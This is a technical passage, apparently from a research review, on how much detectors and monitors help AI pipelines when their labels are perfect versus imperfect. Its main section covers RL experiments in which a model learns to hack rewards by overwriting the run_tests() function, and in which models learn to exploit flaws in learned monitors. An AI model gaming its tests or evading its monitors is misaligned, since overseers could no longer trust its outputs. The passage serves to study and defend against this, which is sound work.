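Agents missed about 39% of the wrong solutions and detected but failed to repair another 31%. If they could repair the missed errors at the same rate as the detected ones, perfect detection would raise the share repaired from about 30% to 49%. Errors that an agent's tests miss may be harder to fix, though, so 49% could be too high.

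### Choosing among several samples

Selection among samples has the same problem with oracles. A model answers a question many times, and a verifier picks an answer. With a perfect verifier, the problem counts as solved if any sample is right. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of success with k samples is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 10% of the time would appear to solve 88% of such problems with 20 samples, but achieving this in practice requires a way to recognise the right sample.

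A real verifier sometimes accepts a wrong answer, which amounts to a detector missing a bad case. If the verifier accepts a share a of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is right with probability:

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)

When p is 10%, and a verifier accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, only 53% of the answers it accepts are right. Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept one, but doesn't change this percentage.

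*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on short programming tasks. Each task's original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger hidden set served as the ground truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Some weaker models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote.

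They then gave one point for each correct program and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even when computing was free. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was larger than the reward, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero.

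The gap remains in newer systems. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, turned the histories of real software projects into chains of 20 coding requests. An agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request, and hidden tests check the result. Ten recent agents completed 51% of the chains on average, while at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 71% of them.

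Getting those extra 20 points requires picking the right attempt. Cuadron and Gupta asked the same ten models to judge finished code, half of it wrong, and the models' judgments were right 53% of the time. Some models accepted nearly everything, and others rejected about half of the correct code. If 51% of attempts are correct and a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones, only 54% of the attempts it accepts will be correct.

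A learned detector can do much better when the choice is easier. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security team at Ant Group, describes a probe that scores how unsafe a reply is while the model writes it. The team sampled 24 short continuations for each of 16 unfinished replies that could turn out safe or unsafe, then completed every continuation eight times. Another model judged the results.

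About 76% of the completions were unsafe. Discarding the half of the continuations with the highest probe scores lowered this to 53%, the same rate an oracle achieved by discarding the worst half. When the team discarded 90%, the probe left 22% unsafe and the oracle almost none. Part of the oracle's advantage is luck, because it was scored on the same completions it used to choose continuations. A continuation that leads to unsafe completions 20% of the time still has a 17% chance of producing eight safe ones.

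### A checker limited by detection

The repair step in Polat and colleagues' chemistry checker works much better because it gives the model the correct value. Its repair rate never fell below 80%, but the checker's recall fell as low as 0.19 for some types of claim.

For formulas, recall was 0.82 and the repair rate was 0.97. If we leave out false alarms, the error formula derived earlier gives:

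- with the measured recall of 0.82 and repair rate of 0.97, 4.5%, as calculated earlier
- with perfect recall, 0.22 × (1 − 0.97) ≈ 0.7%
- with perfect repair, 0.22 × (1 − 0.82) ≈ 4.0%

Perfect detection would remove about 85% of the remaining errors, while perfect repair would remove only about 12%. The 0.7% ceiling assumes that the model would accept corrections for the errors the checker missed as readily as for those it caught. Another experiment in the paper suggests this is reasonable. When the researchers put the right facts into the prompt from the start, only 0.3% of the formulas the model stated were wrong. But 42% of those replies contained no formula that the grader could read, so the comparison covers only part of the test.

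Almost all of the benefit went to the weaker models. Formula errors fell from 46% to 1% for Qwen and from 20% to 2% for DeepSeek, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 made few errors and showed no significant change. Models with high error rates benefited only if the checker caught their errors. Qwen got 59% of formation energies wrong, but the checker caught none of its 57 errors, so its accuracy didn't improve. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model in an additional test, got half of its formulas wrong, but the checker's recall was close to zero only because it couldn't read the subscript characters in the model's formulas.

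The overall error rate for formation energies fell from 31% to 24%, and chance may account for part of this. 45 answers went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. The checker's recall was 0.19, so it can have caught only about 22 of the roughly 115 errors, and about half of the 45 corrections must have had another cause. The corrected answers were the majority result of three new runs, while the baseline was a single run. Running the models again without the checker would show how much of the improvement came from this difference.

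### Why a better detector didn't help

Polat and colleagues added a second detector to raise the low recall on formation energies. It sampled several answers from the model and flagged the claim if they disagreed. Recall rose from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy stayed the same or got slightly worse.

The second detector had no correct value to supply, so the model had to generate a new answer without one, and only 46% of the new answers were correct. The 0.7% ceiling for formulas therefore applies only to a detector that supplies the correct value with every flag.

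It also raised far too many false alarms. For Claude Sonnet 5, it flagged 94% of the right answers, and only 28% of its flags were correct. If the repair rate for wrong answers is also 46%, spoiling about 18% of the flagged right answers would cancel the gain. The researchers didn't separate these two causes, so they make no causal claim about accuracy.

Sampling can still help when the model has seen the correct value but doesn't give it reliably. Choosing the best of eight answers left 21% of formation energies wrong, compared with 24% for the checker. It needed about eight times as many model calls as a single answer, while the checker needed 1.75 times as many. For rare formulas that the model never learned, all eight samples were usually wrong.

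### Ideal parts and real ones

The same study measured three ways in which an ideal component differed from a real one.

The checker had lower recall in the running system than on stored answers. The share of errors it found fell from 92% to 82% for formulas and from 31% to 19% for formation energies. Using the recall from stored answers would predict a final formula error rate of 2.4% instead of 4.5%.

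Replacing an oracle retriever with a live one made a larger difference. The oracle retriever took its facts from the same records the researchers used as ground truth, so it always had the right fact. The live retriever had to find each substance by name in a public database. It found all 141 molecules and did as well as the oracle on formulas. But it found only 27 of 127 crystals for the space-group questions and 23 of 101 entries for the formation-energy questions. It often returned the most stable form of a compound rather than the one in the question. Error rates on these questions stayed near the baseline, and more than half of the replies gave no usable answer.

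The oracle retriever wasn't always an upper bound. With wrong and missing answers both counted as failures, the oracle retriever failed on 43% of formula questions and the checker on 25%. Many of the oracle's "missing" answers contained the right formula in a form the grader didn't recognise. When the researchers told the model to restate the retrieved value, failures on formation energy fell from 25% to 1%.

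The third gap was in the reference values. Of the 116 band-gap "errors", 107 were correct experimental values, and accepting both calculated and experimental values reduced the measured error rate from 34.6% to zero. If the checker had acted on these flags, it would have prompted models to replace right answers with wrong ones, and its high repair rate suggests that they would usually have done so. In a smaller test on physical constants, an outdated reference value did cause the checker to spoil correct answers from the two strongest models. Correcting that value eliminated the harm.

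Grading errors can also make an intervention look better than it is. In the first results for physical constants, the checker appeared to raise accuracy from 84% to 99%. An audit found that about 23 of the 29 answers originally marked wrong were correct values in scientific notation that the grader had misread. The checker had only made the models write these values in a form the grader could read. With a better grader, accuracy was 95.0% without the checker and 95.7% with it.

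Correcting a fact helps only if the final answer depends on it. On 52 tasks that used chemical facts in a calculation or comparison, the checker changed accuracy from 83% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all the flags the researchers audited were for facts that didn't affect the answer. Accuracy rose to 90% when the checker also verified the result of the calculation.

### Coding agents that are told they have failed

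Cuadron and Gupta tested what happens when a detector is always right but gives no details. In their "Verified" arm, whenever the agent's code failed the hidden tests, the agent received a message that verification had failed, with a request for a fix but not the name of the failing test. The agent then had one round to repair its work.

The share repaired depends on the setting and on what counts as a repair.

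| Setting | What counts as repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, five models | failed requests that pass after one repair round | 29–45% |
| New conversation, two models | failed requests that pass after one repair round | 13–17% |
| New conversation, ten models | newly failing tests that pass after the next request | 28–60%, compared with 8–30% without the message |

The baseline matters because agents later fixed some broken tests without being warned, as the last row shows. Repair was also harder in a new conversation, where the agent had to work out again what it had built.

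With the message, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Gains ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, and seven of the ten were clearly larger than chance. Even so, between 26% and 55% of the chains still failed. Detection was perfect for the first 19 requests, so most of the remaining failures come from the repair step. (The last request had no repair round.)

With repairs, the share of chains in which a working test broke also rose by 3 to 9 points, because agents changed other parts of the project while fixing the reported failure. An oracle that flags only failed requests therefore doesn't prevent all harm when the intervention can affect work outside the flagged request.

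More informative feedback helped more than repeated warnings. In the same conversation, naming the failing test raised the repair rate from 30% to about 46% for GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Repeating the bare message took about three rounds to reach the same rate. In new conversations, naming the test raised the rate from 17% to 45% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 13% to 37% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The low repair rates were therefore partly due to the message, not only the agents' ability.

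False alarms did little harm when the conversation continued. Cuadron and Gupta told two agents that correct work had failed, and the agents broke it less than 2% of the time. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points. But rejecting half of the correct submissions removed most of the benefit, because even a small break rate adds up over 20 requests.

### A learned gate for medical errors

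The *SingProbe Technical Report* tests a method for correcting a medical language model's answers as it writes them. A learned detector uses the model's internal states to estimate the risk that the answer is heading towards an error, such as a wrong dose. The system starts to steer the model's choice of words only if that risk is high enough.

The steering uses a second version of the model that the team trained to make medical mistakes. At each step, the system compares the scores that the two versions give to possible next words, or parts of words, and calculates:

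new score = (1 + α) × original model's score − α × flawed model's score

Words that the flawed version favours become less likely. In the main setup, α was 2 and the system chose among the original model's 50 most likely words. The table compares results for all answers with results for answers where the gate opened.

| Change in the answer | All answers | Gate opened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to safe or uncertain | 25.03% | 30.27% | 0.827 |
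| Wrong to safe | 12.58% | 15.22% | 0.827 |
| Safe to wrong or uncertain | 1.84% | 6.78% | 0.271 |

A gate that opened on a random 82.7% of the wrong answers and left the rest unchanged would show the same increase from 25.03% to 30.27%, because the overall rate would be 0.827 × 30.27%, or 25.03%. The increase therefore doesn't support the report's interpretation that the gate selects errors that are easier to correct. The two rates for complete correction have the same ratio, as do those from a second setup that limits steering to 64 tokens.

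Testing the claim requires steering every wrong answer, including the 17.3% that the gate skipped. The gate selected the more correctable answers only if fewer than 30.27% of the skipped ones would improve. The team tested always-on steering on general benchmarks but didn't report results for it on medical correction.

The gate opened on about 83% of wrong answers and 27% of safe ones, which suggests that it can distinguish between them. A perfect gate would raise the share of errors mitigated only from 25% to about 30%, assuming the skipped errors were as correctable as the others. Only half of the mitigated errors would become fully safe answers, so the steering method most needs improvement.

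The gate is more useful for preventing steering on tasks where steering does harm. Always-on steering lowered the model's average score on two maths competitions from 66.7% to 60.0%. With the gate, the score stayed at 66.7% because the gate never opened on those problems.

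## Experiments in training with ground-truth monitors

When a detector is used in training, its labels change the model, and the changed model then writes the next answers to be labelled. An oracle ablation therefore has to repeat the whole training run with true labels, because relabelling old answers wouldn't show what the model would have learned. Researchers have done this mainly for reward hacking, and they usually call the detector a monitor.

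### A coding task with a loophole

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high rewards. Here, the model earned 3 points for a correct program and 0.5 for properly formatted code.

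The prompt included the name of the function that would check the program, run_tests(). If the model's answer defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real one, so a wrong program could earn full marks. The prompt didn't describe this loophole. The ground-truth label marks an answer as a hack only if the program passes the model's own test and fails the real ones.

| Type of answer | Overwrites the test | Passes the real tests | Reward | Labelled as a hack |
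|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | yes | no | 3.5 | yes |
| Failed attempt to hack | yes | no | 0.5 | no |
| Correct, with an overwritten test | yes | yes | 3.5 | no |
| Correct | no | yes | 3.5 | no |
| Incorrect | no | no | 0.5 | no |

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Training lasted 200 steps, and the model found the loophole after about 80 to 100. In the final evaluation, models trained without intervention hacked in about 79% of their answers, averaged over three random seeds. Another 14% of answers were correct but still overwrote the test. The evaluation used other names for the test function, so the models hadn't simply memorised one name.

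### Penalty and screening with true labels

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write 16 answers to each problem. It compares each answer's reward with the group's average and makes the above-average answers more likely. A detector can intervene before this comparison in two ways:

- **Penalty** subtracts 3 points from each flagged answer, which cancels the reward for correctness.
- **Screening** removes flagged answers from the group, so they have no effect on the comparison or the update.

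Suppose a group contains four hacks, two correct answers and ten incorrect ones. Without intervention, the average reward is 1.625 and each hack scores 3.5, well above the average. With the penalty, each hack scores 0.5 and the average is 0.875, so the update makes hacks less likely. With screening, the remaining 12 answers average 1, and the update neither encourages nor discourages the hacks.

With true labels, the models hacked in about 0% of evaluation answers after training with the penalty and 0.9% after training with screening. Both groups also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. The researchers hadn't expected this and have no tested explanation for it. On this evidence, both interventions were good enough to justify work on a detector.

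### Why screening leaked

Screening removed every hack from the updates, but the 0.9% still arose because the label did not cover correct answers that also overwrote the test. These answers earned 3.5 points, so training could still reward overwriting. Attempts to overwrite the test kept increasing, and some were hacks because the program was wrong. The penalty avoided this because a penalised hack contains the same overwriting code, so making the hack less likely also discourages that code in other answers.

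The problem looked minor in the earlier experiment, which had only three short runs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten seeds and 400 training steps. With ground-truth screening, hacking broke out in four of the ten runs, meaning that hacks came to outnumber correct answers during training. Three runs without a breakout can't rule out a breakout rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence, so the two results are compatible.

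The oracle made no mistakes by its own definition, so this failure shows that screening needs a label that also covers the behaviour leading up to a hack, not that screening can't work. A detector that flags every overwritten test would produce false positives under the oracle's narrow label, but might protect the model better than the oracle did.

### Detectors that make mistakes

*Steering RL Training* also tested degraded oracles, made by flipping true labels at random until 90% or 70% of the verdicts were correct. It compared these with a linear probe and a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe was trained on hacks and honest answers to problems held out from RL training. The judge's prompt described the kinds of hack to look for.

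| Detector | Accuracy | Result with penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 100% | about 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Degraded oracle | 90% | 15% hacking on average; one of three runs failed | less effective than penalty |
| Degraded oracle | 70% | no run above 20% hacking | less effective than penalty |
| Probe | 80% during penalty training | 0% hacking | one of three runs failed |
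| Judge | 67% on held-out answers, about 50% in training | no run above 20% hacking | two of three runs failed |

Monitor accuracy doesn't predict these results well. The probe with the penalty did better than the 90% oracle, and so did the 70% oracle, even though it made the same kind of random errors three times as often. Most runs either stayed almost free of hacking or ended with a hacking rate of 40% to 60%, so one run can determine an arm's average. The 15% average for the 90% oracle implies that its failed run ended at about 45%. With three seeds per arm, the difference between one failure and none could be due to chance.

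The probe's 80% also measures something different from the oracle's 90%. A run of 200 steps with 256 answers each produces 51,200 answers, and no run with the probe and penalty contained more than three hacks. Nearly all the probe's errors were therefore false alarms, on about a fifth of the honest answers, so the 80% barely reflects its recall. The 90% oracle missed one hack in ten by design.

The judge had a similar imbalance. It caught about 85% to 95% of the hacks in training, so its low accuracy came largely from false alarms. Some of these may have been useful, since its accuracy on held-out answers was 67% when only full hacks counted as bad cases but 84% when attempted hacks counted too. The researchers suggest that the probe, too, may have detected precursors of hacking, but they didn't test this.

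Accuracy was a better guide to how well the models learned to code. Across runs, it correlated with final coding performance at 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for the penalty, but had no significant relationship with hacking. False alarms shrink the useful part of each batch under screening and punish good code under the penalty. At equal accuracy, screening left performance 2.3 percentage points higher than the penalty did.

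### When a penalty makes honesty pay

The rewards allow a rough calculation of how good a detector has to be. Let P be the penalty and s the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem. As before, r_d is the recall and φ the false-positive rate. If every hack passes its own test and every answer is properly formatted, the average rewards are:

hack: 3.5 − r_d·P

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − φ·P

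The honest attempt pays more when:

(r_d − φ)·P > 3(1 − s)

The difference r_d − φ also determined a detector's advantage over random flags. With a penalty of 3, honesty earns more reward only if this difference exceeds 1 − s, where s is the model's success rate on a problem. For the 90% oracle, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so honesty earns more only on problems that the model solves more than 20% of the time. The model's average success rate on the training problems was roughly 20% at the start, so this detector was near the threshold.

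Once the model solves 35% of problems, a hack earns 0.8 on average under the 90% oracle, and an honest attempt earns 1.25. But GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so hacks can still earn more than honest attempts on the hardest problems. With a penalty above 3.75, honest attempts would earn more on average on every problem, even those the model never solves, but false alarms would do more damage.

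Screening has no such threshold because it never makes a caught hack less attractive than an honest answer. Any hack the detector misses keeps its full reward. If the detector also removes many honest answers, the missed hacks have more influence on the update.

The calculation doesn't account for what happens over the course of training. If the judge flagged half of the honest answers and 90% of the hacks, the difference between these rates would be only 0.4, too small for a penalty of 3 to work on most problems. Yet no run with the judge and the penalty ended above 20% hacking. Hacks are rare at first, and if the first few are penalised, the model may not produce enough of them for the average reward to matter.

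### Ten seeds and new detectors

The 2026 study found the opposite ranking of learned detectors and degraded oracles. This time the main probe had learned from general examples of deception and related behaviour, not from hacks in the coding task, and the main judge was Qwen3 235B. The table compares the probe and the judge on held-out coding answers before training.

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall minus false-positive rate |
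|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded oracle | 90% | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Degraded oracle | 70% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 41 points |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 64 points |

Most runs still hacked when the penalty was based on the probe or the judge. Both degraded oracles suppressed hacks and preserved coding performance at least as well as the learned detectors. This result is unexpected for the 70% oracle, which was level with the probe and well behind the judge in the table's last column.

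During training, models can learn to exploit systematic flaws in a learned detector. A fixed oracle can't show this effect because it makes either no errors or only random ones. Measuring it requires scoring the learned detector against ground truth throughout training. In the 2025 runs where the model hacked, detector accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training, while it changed little in the other runs.

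A second learned detector may not reveal a decline in the first one's accuracy. In three runs that used the Qwen judge in training, its accuracy fell by 43%. On the same runs, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training also fell, by 30% to 34%. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but the result is a reason to keep some true labels for auditing.

Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost identical accuracy, recall and false-positive rates as judges on the held-out answers. But models trained with GLM as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges generally held up better in training. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict helped Qwen but made GLM worse.

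### Advice for designing the detector

Wong and colleagues recommend setting the detector to catch as many hacks as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. Weak or infrequent penalties failed to stop hacking, and there was less hacking in runs where the penalty made up more of the reward. But too strong a penalty can overwhelm the reward for solving the task. When the penalty varied with the detector's score and was twice the usual size, the model ended up producing worthless answers in 40% of runs.

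They also recommend training on easier problems. Without a detector, hacking appeared in every run on the standard problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set, and it began about 70 steps later on average. This agrees with the threshold above, since a model gains less from hacking when it is more likely to solve the problem honestly.

The choice between penalty and screening depends on the detector. Screening had no advantage for judges, but Wong and colleagues prefer it for probes because it puts less pressure on the model to adapt to the probe. Some hacks still got through. In the 2025 result, the probe worked best with the penalty instead, but that probe had been trained on the same loophole. Wong and colleagues still recommend such specialised probes where examples of the hack are available.

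They tried these changes in two other tasks. In a medical chat task, the model earned full marks for agreeing with a physician's answer and half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In a biography task, the reward gave extra weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to invent facts. The table shows changes in the hacking rate compared with training without a detector.

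| Task and detector | First design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | no reduction | 22.4 points lower |
| Medical chat, judge | some reduction | 23.2 points lower |
| Biography, probe | no reduction | 9 points lower |
| Biography, judge | no reduction | 86.2 points lower |

Both improved designs for medical chat reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. The biography probe remained poor because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training, compared with 68% of the bad cases in earlier data. The best biography judge eliminated hacking as the label defined it, but the reference text supported only 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies, compared with 49% for models trained without the extra weight on detail.

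The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claims that better designs reduced hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The full paper concludes more cautiously that no method fully prevented hacking without some effect on performance. All these results come from one small model that answered without reasoning first, on tasks with known loopholes, so they don't establish how the designs would perform on larger models or on hacks that nobody has defined in advance.

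### Comparing a filter with the true reward

An oracle can also replace the reward. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used such an oracle as the standard for their method, MCVL. Their agents are much simpler than language models and either move through small grid worlds or control simulated robots. They learn from stored experiences, each consisting of a situation, an action, the reward and what happened next.

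MCVL acts as a gate on that collection. When a new experience arrives, the method:

1. makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it
2. uses the agent's current estimates of reward and future value to score how well each copy would perform
3. keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other

In one grid world, the agent's intended task is to move a box upwards, but a faulty button gives it 5 points. Pressing the button repeatedly moves the box down. A copy of the agent trained on the button's reward would press it repeatedly. This copy scores badly because the current estimates come from practice without the button, so the gate discards the experience. In a variant where the button doesn't interfere with the task, the gate lets the same reward through.

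The gate evaluates the effect of learning from an experience, so it is closer to a benefit oracle than to a detector that labels the experience as good or bad. In four grid worlds and three robot tasks, with ten seeds each, ordinary agents trained on the faulty reward hacked it, while MCVL achieved true performance comparable to that of agents trained on the true reward. A better gate could therefore have added little in these tasks.

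#### What the guarantee says

Opryshko and colleagues also prove how the gate's reliability depends on the accuracy of its scores. Let J(π) be the true long-term reward of a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and Ĵ(π) the gate's estimate. Suppose that |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| is at most ε for both copies. Each score can be wrong by ε, so their difference can be wrong by 2ε. It follows that:

- the gate rejects every experience that would lower the true reward by more than 2ε
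- the gate accepts every experience that would raise the true reward by 2ε or more

Between these limits, the gate may accept or reject an experience. With a perfect estimate, ε is zero and the gate rejects exactly the experiences that would make the copy worse. The guarantee applies to one decision at a time, so it doesn't rule out small losses adding up over many decisions.

The score combines predicted rewards over n steps with an estimate of all later rewards. If the predicted reward is wrong by at most ε_R and the estimate of later rewards by at most ε_Q, then with an exact simulator:

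ε ≤ ε_R·(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ·ε_Q

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose γ is 0.9, ε_R is 0.1 and ε_Q is 2. With n = 10, the bound on ε is 1.35, so the gate is guaranteed to catch only losses above 2.7. With n = 50, the bound falls to about 1.0, so the gate is guaranteed to catch losses above about 2.0. Looking further ahead helps here because the reward predictions are more reliable than the estimate of later rewards.

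The guarantee doesn't show that a small ε is achievable. The method needs initial data free of hacks, and without it did no better than an ordinary agent. If the agent's estimates already give the hack a high value, the gate will let it through. The main experiments also scored the copies using the true rules of the simulated world, and many real systems have no equivalent. A learned model of the world worked as well in the box task, the only one where Opryshko and colleagues tried it.

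Discarding suspect experiences worked better than replacing their rewards with a punishment, the opposite of the result for language models with ground-truth labels. The punished experiences stayed in the collection and discouraged both copies from hacking. The copies then behaved more alike, so the gate had less to detect and became a weaker detector.

### Perfect and noisy labels in training data

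Researchers can also compare perfect and imperfect labels during pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text before any reinforcement learning. A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by using a detector to find the relevant documents and deleting them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) compared this approach with an intervention designed to tolerate missed documents.

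The SGTM method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted knowledge. Text labelled as unwanted can change only that part, and text confidently labelled as safe trains the model with that part switched off. Unlabelled text can change the whole network. After training, the developer sets the weights in the reserved part to zero.

In a controlled test, researchers used children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They knew the language of every story, so they could compare a perfect filter with one that missed a chosen share of the Spanish text. They measured knowledge by loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less accurately.

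Filtering quickly became less effective when the detector missed even a few stories. When the detector missed 1% of the Spanish text, SGTM removed almost as much Spanish as a perfect filter did, and more than a filter that also missed 1%. SGTM made the model's English slightly worse, by about as much as stopping the filtered model's training at 80% would.

The gap was larger when the detector missed 144 million tokens, or 20% of the Spanish text. The SGTM model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the missed amount. With filtering, the model learns from all of the missed text. SGTM's leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

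An experiment with only perfect labels would have favoured filtering, because filtering is simpler and SGTM isn't meant to beat it when every label is right. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did at every error rate above zero that Shilov and colleagues tested. The intervention that works best with an oracle detector may therefore not work best with a detector that makes mistakes, so developers should also compare interventions with a degraded oracle.

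Shilov and colleagues then trained a larger model, with 254 million parameters, on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The labels came from a real topic classifier that gave each article one subject, so articles labelled medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. At the same performance on other topics, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than deleting only the biology articles or deleting those on neighbouring subjects too. It needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance as a model trained on unfiltered data.

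The removal was also hard to reverse. When the researchers retrained the models on biology, the SGTM model needed 92 million tokens to recover the knowledge, as many as the model with the stricter filter. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training needed only 13 million. These models are far smaller than current commercial systems, and the experiments measured how well they predicted text, so the results don't show whether SGTM would remove a dangerous skill from a large model.

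## From a perfect detector to a real one

An oracle ablation measures the outcome with perfect detection, but a team has to decide whether to deploy a detector that makes mistakes. The team can estimate the outcome with that detector by adding errors to the oracle and measuring how quickly the benefit shrinks as errors increase. The estimate depends on which errors the team adds, and random errors usually make a pipeline look better than it is.

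### Adding a detector's errors to the oracle

The simulation has four steps:

1. Run the real detector on labelled cases from the pipeline. Record which cases it flags, when it flags them and what kind of case each one is.
2. Start from the true labels, then remove some correct flags and add some false ones at the measured rates.
3. Run the intervention on these flags and score the final outcomes, using several random draws.
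4. Repeat with other values of recall and false-positive rate, and plot the outcome against both.

If the intervention acts only once on each case, the third step needs few new runs. The team can run every case once with a flag and once without, then use the recorded outcome that matches the simulated verdict. If an agent can receive several flags, the team needs new runs because each flag changes what the agent does next.

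The plot should include a break-even line, where the pipeline repairs as many cases as it spoils. If the repair and break rates are the same for all cases, the error formula gives:

r_d/φ = (1 − e₀)·ρ / (e₀·r_p)

This is a straight line through the origin. For the earlier example with 10,000 requests, the right-hand side is about 12.4, so the detector must flag harmful replies at more than 12.4 times the rate at which it flags harmless ones. Its actual ratio is 0.7/0.02, or 35.

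The team should also compare the simulated result with the real detector's result at the same recall and false-positive rate. If the pipeline does worse with the real detector, the detector's errors probably follow a pattern that the simulation left out. The table lists four such patterns.

| Errors | Example | How to simulate them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a filter misses 30% of harmful replies of every kind | flip true labels with a fixed probability |
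| Concentrated in one kind of case | a filter misses most requests written in code | set separate error rates for each kind |
| Late | a monitor flags a payment after it has gone through | delay each flag, using the detector's measured delays |
| Growing under new conditions | a filter trained on English receives Swahili | use error rates measured on kinds of case left out of training |

### When harmful cases are rare

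Many serious harms occur in far fewer than 1% of requests. The next table shows results for the same detector and intervention on 10,000 requests, with different shares of harmful requests.

| | Balanced test set (50% harmful) | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies without the pipeline | 5,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Harmful replies repaired | 2,800 | 56 | 5.6 |
| Harmless replies spoiled | 10 | 20 | 20 |
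| Share of flags that are correct | 97% | 26% | 3% |
| Break-even false-positive rate | none | 5.7% | 0.56% |

At 0.1%, the pipeline repairs about six replies and spoils about 20, so it leaves 24 errors, compared with 10 without it. To break even, the detector's false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.56%, which would raise its ratio from 35 to about 125. If one harmful reply is as bad as ten spoiled ones, the break-even false-positive rate rises to 5.6% and the pipeline is worth using again.

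A balanced test set hides this problem. The detector's recall and false-positive rate are the same in every column, but when half of the cases are harmful, even flagging every reply does more good than harm. The oracle result also hides it, because an oracle never raises a false alarm and removes 80% of the harmful replies however rare they are.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues calculated this effect in *StepShield* (2026) for detectors that watch coding agents for violations such as stealing data or deleting files. A detector based on GPT-4.1-mini had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. On a balanced test set, about 94% of its flags were correct, but only 60% would be correct if 8.1% of runs contained a violation. For a detector made of 847 pattern-matching rules, the share of correct flags would fall from 53% to 9%.

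### Why random errors are usually the kindest assumption

An oracle degraded with random errors misses mild and severe cases at the same rate. Suppose that 90 of the 100 harmful replies do one unit of harm each and the other 10 do 20 each, for a total of 290. At a recall of 0.7, the detector flags 63 mild replies and seven severe ones. The intervention repairs 80% of them, which removes 162 units, or 56% of the harm.

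Now suppose the severe replies go to people who disguise their requests, and the detector misses all 10 severe replies along with 20 mild ones. Its recall is still 0.7, and the pipeline still repairs 56 replies, but these repairs remove only 56 units of harm, or 19% of the total. Severity plays the same role here as ease of repair did in the covariance term.

It is rarely safe to assume that the worst cases are the easiest to detect, because people who want help with something seriously harmful have the most reason to evade a detector. If those cases were the easiest to detect, assuming random errors would be too pessimistic.

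Random errors also do less harm when a detector has several chances to catch the same behaviour. If bad behaviour lasts for three steps and the detector independently misses 30% of steps, it misses all three only 2.7% of the time. If it misses them because the behaviour is unlike anything in its training data, it will probably miss all three, and up to 30% of cases will get through. Unlike random errors, learned detectors can also have flaws that a model can exploit, as in the reward-hacking experiments where randomly degraded oracles suppressed hacking better than learned detectors did.

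### Simulated errors in self-driving cars

Research on self-driving cars has the most developed methods for simulating realistic errors. A car's planner, the software that chooses its path, relies on a perception system to locate other road users, but researchers often test planners with the true positions instead. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) describes a degraded oracle, a "perception error model" that takes the true list of objects, adds errors and passes the result to the driving software.

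Piazzoni and colleagues explain why average accuracy is a poor guide to safety. If a detector misses one car for many brief moments and another for a single long stretch, the long gap can be more dangerous even if the total time is the same. An error about a distant parked car may not matter at all. The effect also depends on the planner, since one planner may handle false alarms well and misclassified objects badly, while another does the reverse. *CoPEM* (2022) shows how to simulate errors concentrated in particular cases by giving each region around the self-driving car its own detection rate and range of position errors.

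Driving researchers have used such models for both comparisons described above. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes two earlier studies. One compared simulated errors with a real object detector and with ground truth. The other measured how much error a car could tolerate before it crashed in a simple scenario.

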